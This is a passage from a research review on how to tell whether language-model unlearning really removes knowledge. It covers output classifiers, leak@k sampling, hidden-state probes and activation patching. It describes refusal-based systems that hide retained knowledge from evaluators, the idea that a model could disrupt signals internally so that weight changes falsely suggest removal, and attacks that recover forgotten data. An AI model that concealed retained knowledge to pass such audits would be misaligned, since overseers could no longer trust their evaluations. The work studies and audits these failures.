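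With the rules in the prompt, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 28.9% on biology and from 57.9% to 28.7% on cybersecurity, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 74.7% to 73.3%. The model refused 91.1% of the biology questions and 88.8% of the cybersecurity ones. If each refusal is scored as a 25% guess and the model answers the remaining questions as accurately as before, the expected scores are 29.9% and 28.7%, close to the reported figures. The accuracy near 25% may therefore come from how the evaluator scores refusals, and the model may still prefer some answer options to others.

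In the version with rules in the prompt, the model writes, for each question, a verdict on whether a rule applies and an answer as if there were no rules. If the verdict is that a rule applies, the system replaces the answer with a refusal. Anyone who could read the raw output would see the forbidden answer.

These systems produce near-chance accuracy and uninformative logits with unchanged weights, so such outputs do not show that knowledge has been removed from a model. No further tests are needed to know that the knowledge is still there, because switching off the prompt classifier returns Zephyr-7B to 64.2% on biology, and deleting a rule from ICCU cancels the corresponding request. Pan and Wang acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the weights.

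An evaluator with access to the weights could easily see that they had not changed, so these systems would mislead only someone who relied on the outputs. But a model could learn to do the same thing internally, detecting the topic in its early layers and disrupting the signal before it reaches the later ones. Liu and colleagues suggest, as future work, building the classifier into the language model. There would then be no separate component to switch off, and the changed weights could be mistaken for evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

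### When controlling the output is enough

Unchanged weights may be acceptable for a company that offers a model only through its own servers. Users receive text and perhaps logits, and can reach the model only through the classifier or the rules. The company can prevent misuse without removing knowledge from the model, and it avoids the damage to other abilities that further training often causes. Liu and colleagues design their system for this setting and say that anyone with the weights can bypass it.

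The most important measure for such a company is how often the control misses a question, because the unchanged model answers each missed question with its full knowledge. Liu and colleagues' first classifier for TOFU missed 7.5% of questions with jailbreak-like text added before or after them. Training on more varied prompts reduced this to 1.8%. Their first classifiers for WMDP had a more basic flaw, as they had learned to rely on the subject named in the prompt's opening line and had to be retrained without that line. Average confidence on the standard questions would not have revealed either weakness.

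Control over outputs does not help a developer who releases the weights, and it may not satisfy a legal duty to delete personal data.

### Abnormal confidence as a trace

Flat or extreme scores can also reveal what a developer tried to hide. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* compares base models with versions unlearned on WMDP. The table shows the average entropy of the next-token distribution.

| Model | WMDP: base | WMDP: RMU | WMDP: NPO | MMLU: base | MMLU: RMU | MMLU: NPO |
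|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 1.96 | 3.88 | 0.00 | 3.37 | 3.48 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.43 | 7.29 | 0.00 | 5.56 | 5.81 | 1.26 |
| Yi-34B | 1.84 | 4.21 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 2.07 | 5.97 |

RMU made the probabilities much flatter on WMDP but barely changed them on MMLU. This comparison is a version of the control that Dang and colleagues' MaxLogit experiment lacked, and it suggests that RMU's effect on confidence is largely specific to the topic. NPO made the probabilities sharper on WMDP, and two of the models put almost all their probability on a single next token.

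Someone with an unlearned model can use such differences to find the forgotten topic. The researchers built a detector from four measures: entropy, the highest probability, the total probability of the most likely tokens, and the distance from the base model's probabilities. They set it up on Zephyr-7B after NPO, then applied it to other unlearned models. It could tell forget-set prompts from unrelated ones more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The distance measure requires the base model, which is often available for open models but not for commercial ones.

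The researchers also tested whether classifiers could tell that a model had undergone unlearning at all. They trained the classifiers on answers from each base model and its unlearned version, then tested them on answers to new prompts. Guessing would again score 50%.

| Model after RMU | WMDP answers | MMLU answers | General chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
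| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

Classifiers detected NPO with at least 98.9% accuracy for every model and type of prompt, because NPO had visibly damaged the text. Classifiers using the final hidden states also detected RMU with at least 98.3% accuracy, even on unrelated prompts. All these classifiers were trained on examples from both the original and unlearned versions of the model they were tested on. For classifiers trained on one model and tested on another, accuracy ranged from near chance to 99%.

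Outputs reveal much less when the developer removes a single fact. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues used gradient difference to make copies of Llama 2 7B forget one question-answer pair each. An attacker then had to pick the unlearned question out of five, without being given the answers. The table shows how often each method succeeded on 101 models when the five questions covered different subjects.

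| Information used | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% |
| GPT-4's reading of the model's answers | 22.5% |
| Prediction error on the question | 19.8% |
| Lowest prediction error over several generated answers | 22.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the added layers relative to the rest | 99.0% |

The standard error for guessing is about 4 points, so none of the three methods based on outputs was reliably better than chance. The gradients measure how strongly each question would change the parameters in further training, and computing them requires the weights. The last method also relies on Mou and colleagues having stored the unlearning changes in small added layers. A developer who merged those layers into the rest of the model would prevent that direct comparison. With the layers kept separate, a two-stage version of the attack found the right question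 among 2,878 possibilities for 27 of 30 models.

DF-MCQ probably leaves a clearer trace in a model's outputs, because it makes the answer options equally likely on every question about a person. Someone with a list of names could ask several multiple-choice questions about each and look for people whose options always get exactly equal probabilities. This wouldn't reveal the answers, but it could reveal who had asked the developer to remove their information. An attacker could then concentrate on recovering facts about those people.

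A model that refuses only when asked about particular people creates a similar risk. Liu and colleagues avoid a fixed refusal partly because a model that had never seen the data would be unlikely to give one. They aim instead to imitate a reference model, which should leave less of a trace than making every answer as uncertain as possible, but also makes the suppressed knowledge harder for an honest auditor to detect.

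## Knowledge that the first answer's confidence does not show

A confidence score describes one answer to one direct question. Evaluators can also sample many answers, ask about related facts or examine the model's hidden states. With these tests, they have often found knowledge in unlearned models whose first answer was wrong or unsure. The tests can also overestimate what a model knows, because a correct answer may be a lucky guess or may depend on information that the test supplied.

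### Sampling many answers

Most unlearning evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same answer every time. Chat services usually sample instead, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose an unlearned model gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 60% and the correct one 2%. Greedy decoding never produces the correct answer, but the chance that it appears at least once in 100 independent samples is

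1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

If the correct answer had a probability of 0.001%, the chance would be only 0.1%. The model could be 60% confident in its first answer in both cases.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that the training had worked, but sampled answers sometimes contained the right keyword. For each question, they calculated an upper bound on the probability that the next sample would leak the answer. The bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

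However, the upper bound depends on the number of samples. If none of 28 samples leaks, the 95% bound is still about 10%, while for 1,024 samples without a leak it is 0.3%. The 38% is therefore the share of questions for which the test could not rule out a leak rate of 10%, and the true rate may be lower on many of them.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how leakage grows with the number of samples. Each answer gets a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten fact it reveals, and leak@k is the expected highest score among k samples:

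leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

If S can only be 0 or 1 and each sample leaks with probability p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, as in the example above. In practice, they draw n = 200 answers to each question and count the number c that leak. The estimate is then

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one leak. With 4 leaks among 200 answers, it is 18.7% for groups of 10.

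The table shows average results for a small Llama model trained to forget 10% of TOFU's authors. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, which samples answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
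| Reference model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The reference model was not trained on these authors, yet within 128 samples it gave the right answer to most questions. Many of TOFU's answers are easy to guess with that many tries. A model that guessed a birth month at random would almost certainly name the right one within 100 tries. In a separate test on news articles, the reference model correctly gave 669 as the new number of a Polish bus route in one of 64 samples, without having trained on the article. A high leak@k therefore indicates retained knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the reference model's.

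By that standard, NPO left knowledge behind. It closed 69% of the gap between the base model and the reference model at one sample, but only 53% at 128 samples. RULE's score of 0.041 is far below the reference model's 0.622, so the RULE model avoids correct answers that a model without the knowledge would often guess. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) compares its method with the retrained model on the same test and reports that one version matches it.

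Similar average leak rates can hide differences between greedy and sampled answers on individual questions. NPO's greedy answers leaked on 19.0% of the questions, and its sampled answers leaked 20.5% of the time. On questions where the greedy answer was safe, 10.7% of the samples leaked. Where the greedy answer leaked, only 62.4% of the samples did, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the average. In this case, the greedy leak rate was already a warning sign, since the reference model's greedy answers leaked on only 8.3% of the questions.

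Leakage also depends on how the model samples. The top-p setting limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. With top-p at 0.2, the model always outputs its top token when that token has a probability of at least 20%. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that at this setting, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more samples, even at a high temperature, although the logits were the same as in the tests that leaked heavily.

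Confidence can also change within an answer. The correct answer to one news question, about the price of a driving test, was £45.50. After the pound sign, the unlearned model gave "4" a probability of 18%, but after writing "£45.5" it gave the final "0" a probability of 86%. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that sampling one unlikely token can lead the model into an answer it then completes with confidence. This example only weakly supports their argument, because it rests on two leaking samples and most prices have two decimal places.

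### Sampling and multiple-choice questions

On the WMDP biology questions, leak@k for multiple-choice accuracy rose with k after RMU but stayed at 26% after NPO. The rise after RMU is weak evidence of knowledge, since a model choosing letters at random has a 90% chance of picking the right one at least once in eight tries. The flat score after NPO suggests the model kept choosing the same letter, which Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute to overly aggressive unlearning.

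They also removed the answer options and had a second model judge free answers. RMU's leakage still rose with more samples under unrestricted sampling, but almost nothing leaked when the settings kept the model close to its top answer. The NPO model produced gibberish and scored zero. The free-answer test gives better evidence because correct answers are harder to guess without options, but it had no reference model to measure how often guesses would succeed.

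Scholten and colleagues propose preventing leaks by making the model more confident. They add a term to NPO's loss that lowers entropy on forget-set questions, and switch to greedy decoding whenever the model is confident enough. On TOFU, the standard deviation of the answers' word overlap with the correct answer was 0.06 with plain NPO and zero with their method. Some of this drop is automatic, since greedy decoding removes all variation. Average confidence on the forget set rose considerably during training, so an evaluator who took low confidence as the sign of forgetting would misjudge this method.

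Word-overlap scores can also be high for wrong answers, as the SVELA models showed. Reisizadeh and colleagues cite an answer that gave an author's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction and still scored 0.8 out of 1. They also tested NPO with the entropy term on their own measure, leak@k, which was 0.246 for one sample and 0.764 for 128, slightly worse than for plain NPO. The two groups used different models and training settings, so these results do not show that adding the entropy term fails in general.

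### Facts that support the forgotten one

A model may be unsure of a fact but still know others that point to it. Wei, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025, not the 2026 paper with the same main title). They used 200 facts that each of two open models knew, taken from YAGO3-10, a large collection built partly from Wikipedia.

For each target fact, the researchers asked the unlearned model about related facts and offered the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They rescaled the logits with a temperature so that the probabilities better matched accuracy. They then kept each related fact to which the model answered "Yes" with an entropy of at most 1 bit, which is the entropy of an even split between "Yes" and one other answer. These facts form a graph of chains up to three steps long. A separate language model rated how strongly the graph supported the target fact,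 from 0 to 5.

The unlearning score is the average relative fall in this rating, so 1 means support for the target disappeared and 0 means no change. The table compares scores based on the target fact alone with scores based on the whole graph. The last column gives the share of nearby facts, irrelevant to the target, on which the model's answers stayed the same. In the first two rows, training changed only small added layers.

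| Model and training | Target alone | With related facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NPO on sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO on questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent on questions | 0.796 | 0.622 | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, gradient ascent on questions | 0.890 | 0.816 | 73.3% |

Including related facts lowered the score by at least 20% in most of the tests. The highest scores often came with heavy damage to nearby knowledge, as in the third row.

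One target was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy of the model's answer from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, so judging by that answer alone, the fact seemed forgotten. But the model still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (0.51 bits) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.44 bits). The judge inferred the target from these two facts.

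The confidence threshold can decide the result. If the evaluator lowered it from 1 bit to 0.5, the first supporting fact, at 0.51 bits, would drop out and the chain would break. Yet 0.51 bits corresponds to a probability of about 89% for "Yes", if the rest goes to one other answer. Wei and colleagues found the same effect for Llama across their test set. Requiring higher confidence removed supporting facts and made unlearning look more successful, although the unlearned model was the same.

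Such an inference would still be possible after exact unlearning, because a model trained without the sentence about Brookfield Place could still know who owns the building. A developer trying to keep the fact secret would still count the inference as a failure. The judge also does the reasoning in this test, and the unlearned model might not connect the facts itself. Wei and colleagues checked the judge's explanations for 50 targets and found that the judge relied only on the facts supplied.

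*ShadowBench* (2026) instead looks for the forgotten subject in the model's reasoning. When the researchers trained a model to unlearn facts about Elon Musk, word overlap with the original answers collapsed after one pass through the data, but their measure of hidden leakage stayed near its maximum of 1 until the model's general abilities broke down. The model still named Musk while working through indirect questions.

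To test whether the name mattered, they took 50 questions that a model had answered correctly and told it not to mention the name in its reasoning. Accuracy dropped from 100% to 63%. Some drop was likely anyway, because they had selected only correct answers and any change of prompt can produce mistakes. Comparing this drop with the one from forbidding an irrelevant word would show how much of it was due to the name.

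### Information in hidden states

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tested whether an unlearned model's hidden states still show that a text belonged to the forget set. They trained one simple classifier on the base model's final hidden states and another on the unlearned model's, and pushed the two to make the same predictions. They measured residual knowledge as the information about membership that both models share. This is at most 1 bit, because a text is either in the forget set or not.

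The table compares it with TOFU's forget quality.

| Model | Llama 8B, forget quality | Llama 8B, residual bits | Gemma 9B, forget quality | Gemma 9B, residual bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Reference model | 1.00 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

On Llama, gradient ascent reached a forget quality of 0.55, which would normally count as a success, but the unlearned model's hidden states kept 0.41 bits of residual knowledge, about 200 times as much as the reference model's. The two measures also rank the methods differently on Gemma, where NPO scores better on forget quality and RMU scores better on residual knowledge.

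The audit does not show that the forgotten facts themselves remain in the model. A hidden state could reveal that a question is about a forgotten author without containing the author's birthplace. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only membership and leave testing for specific sensitive details to future work.

Goel and colleagues also compared their measure directly with output confidence. They tested two rules for when the Llama model should decline to answer after RMU. Forget quality rose from 0.72 to 0.77 when the model declined if the next token's entropy was high, and to 0.83 when it declined if both classifiers confidently identified the question as forgotten material. They conclude that a model can be confident about material it has failed to forget. The comparison supports this only weakly, because all three figures are p-values too high to be evidence of a difference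 from the reference model.

### Moving a hidden state into another model

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* tests whether a model's hidden states still contain the facts. Its score compares the base, unlearned and reference versions of a model. At one layer, the evaluator replaces the base model's hidden states with the unlearned model's at the positions that predict the answer's tokens. If the unlearned states lack the fact, the base model should give the correct answer a lower probability. The evaluator then repeats this with the reference model's states to find how large the drop should be.

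For one author whose genre was historical fiction, the reference model's states at layer 13 lowered the answer's average log-probability by 1.30. A refusal-trained model's states lowered it by 0.30, or 23% as much. Averaging this ratio over layers, with more weight on those where the reference model caused a larger drop, gave a score of 0.21 on a scale from 0 (the fact is intact) to 1 (the fact is as absent as in the reference model).

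A simpler method uses the model's own output matrix to turn each hidden state directly into token scores. For the same fact, this method gave a score of 0.80, which suggests that the fact was mostly gone. According to the researchers, unlearning had changed the form of the hidden states, so the output matrix could no longer decode them, although the base model's later layers still could.

The patching score distinguished models trained with the forget set from those trained without it with an AUROC of 97.1%, slightly better than the truth ratio. The plain probability of the correct answer reached 81.6%. The patching score also rose roughly in proportion to the missing knowledge, with models trained on only half of the forget set scoring between 0.46 and 0.50.

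Among unlearned models, those trained to refuse conflicted most sharply with their visible answers. One model trained to say "I don't know" averaged 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but 0.04 on book titles and 0.03 on people's names. Its refusals therefore hid nearly intact knowledge on most questions. Membership tests based on the probability of the original text also flagged models of this kind, so an evaluator who had the correct answers could still find evidence in their outputs.

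The output and patching scores disagreed in both directions. In one NPO model, output-based membership scores were close to the reference model's (0.88 out of 1), while the patching score was 0.62. UNDIAL, which trains the model on adjusted versions of its own logits, had a patching score of 0.87 but an output score of only 0.09. Most of the knowledge seemed to be gone, even though the outputs differed greatly from the reference model's.

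Because the base model already contains the fact, it might supply some of what the patched state lacks. The comparison with the reference model corrects for part of this, since both sets of states go into the same base model. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by moving hidden states into a model that never learned the facts. On its own, this model correctly predicted 61% of the answer tokens for TOFU's forgotten authors, presumably because many of the tokens are ordinary words that follow from the question. With a hidden state from a model trained on all the authors, it predicted every token correctly.

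A single hidden state can therefore carry the information needed for the next token of an answer. But Kim and colleagues took the states from a model that had not undergone unlearning, so the result supports the technique but does not show how much any unlearned model retains. The patching score has been validated only on TOFU. It cannot exceed 1, so it does not distinguish successful unlearning from excessive damage. Without a reference model, it can still rank methods in almost the same order, but it no longer measures how close any of them is to the target.

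The 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trains a new output layer on each unlearned model's hidden states, using part of the forget set, and tests it on the rest. From results on TOFU, WMDP and a set of news and book texts, the researchers conclude that current unlearning methods mostly leave sensitive information in the hidden states. They argue that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while a trained output layer still recovers the answers as free text. Because the layer is trained on some of the forgotten material, it is unclear how much of what it produces was still in the hidden states and how much it learned during training.

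### When a correct letter overstates what remains

Later training has restored much of the lost accuracy in some unlearned models. Researchers often take this as proof that the models never lost the knowledge, but Feng and colleagues argue that the training may itself add information.

They checked this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU and so could not have been trained on its invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Accuracy on held-out questions then rose significantly. Facts about one invented person should not reveal facts about another, so the model had probably learned patterns in the questions, such as what a correct option tends to look like, and may also have become better at the format. Either would raise an unlearned model's score even if none of the knowledge remained.

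Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Earlier researchers raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55% with an optimised string of 100 tokens. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, and that specifying the answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430. The string therefore had room for the answers, but it probably did not contain them, because the earlier researchers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions.

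In a second, more persuasive experiment, Feng and colleagues optimised a string on a model that had memorised the test, then added it to the questions for an ordinary Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although this model had not undergone unlearning and so had no suppressed answers to recover. A 14-point gain in a model that has undergone unlearning could therefore also come from something other than recovered answers.

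Some regained accuracy may still reflect retained knowledge, but only a gain larger than a reference model's on the same test would count as evidence of it. As with letter and text scoring, the evaluator should also check whether the gain appears in written answers.

A small 2026 study examined unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose WMDP biology accuracy had risen again. Its author sampled questions on which the model's answer had changed and read the accompanying explanations. The table compares these with explanations for questions the model had answered correctly throughout. ILU-RMU is a variant of RMU.

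| Model and questions | Reasoning supports the answer | Text does not support it | Reasoning contradicts it or is incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, answer regained | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, answer regained | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the regained answers had reasoning that supported them, so counting correct letters overstated how much usable knowledge had returned. But supporting reasoning was also missing from 37% to 40% of the answers that had stayed correct, and only about 7% of the original Llama model's explanations were contradictory. Much of the problem was therefore general damage to the models' ability to explain their answers. A more extreme case was an NPO model in the same study, whose accuracy roughly doubled from 27% while its written answers remained incoherent.

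These percentages come from small samples that the author classified by hand, and all the models derive from one original. A correct letter without an explanation is also not necessarily a guess, because a damaged model might recognise the right option but be unable to explain it.
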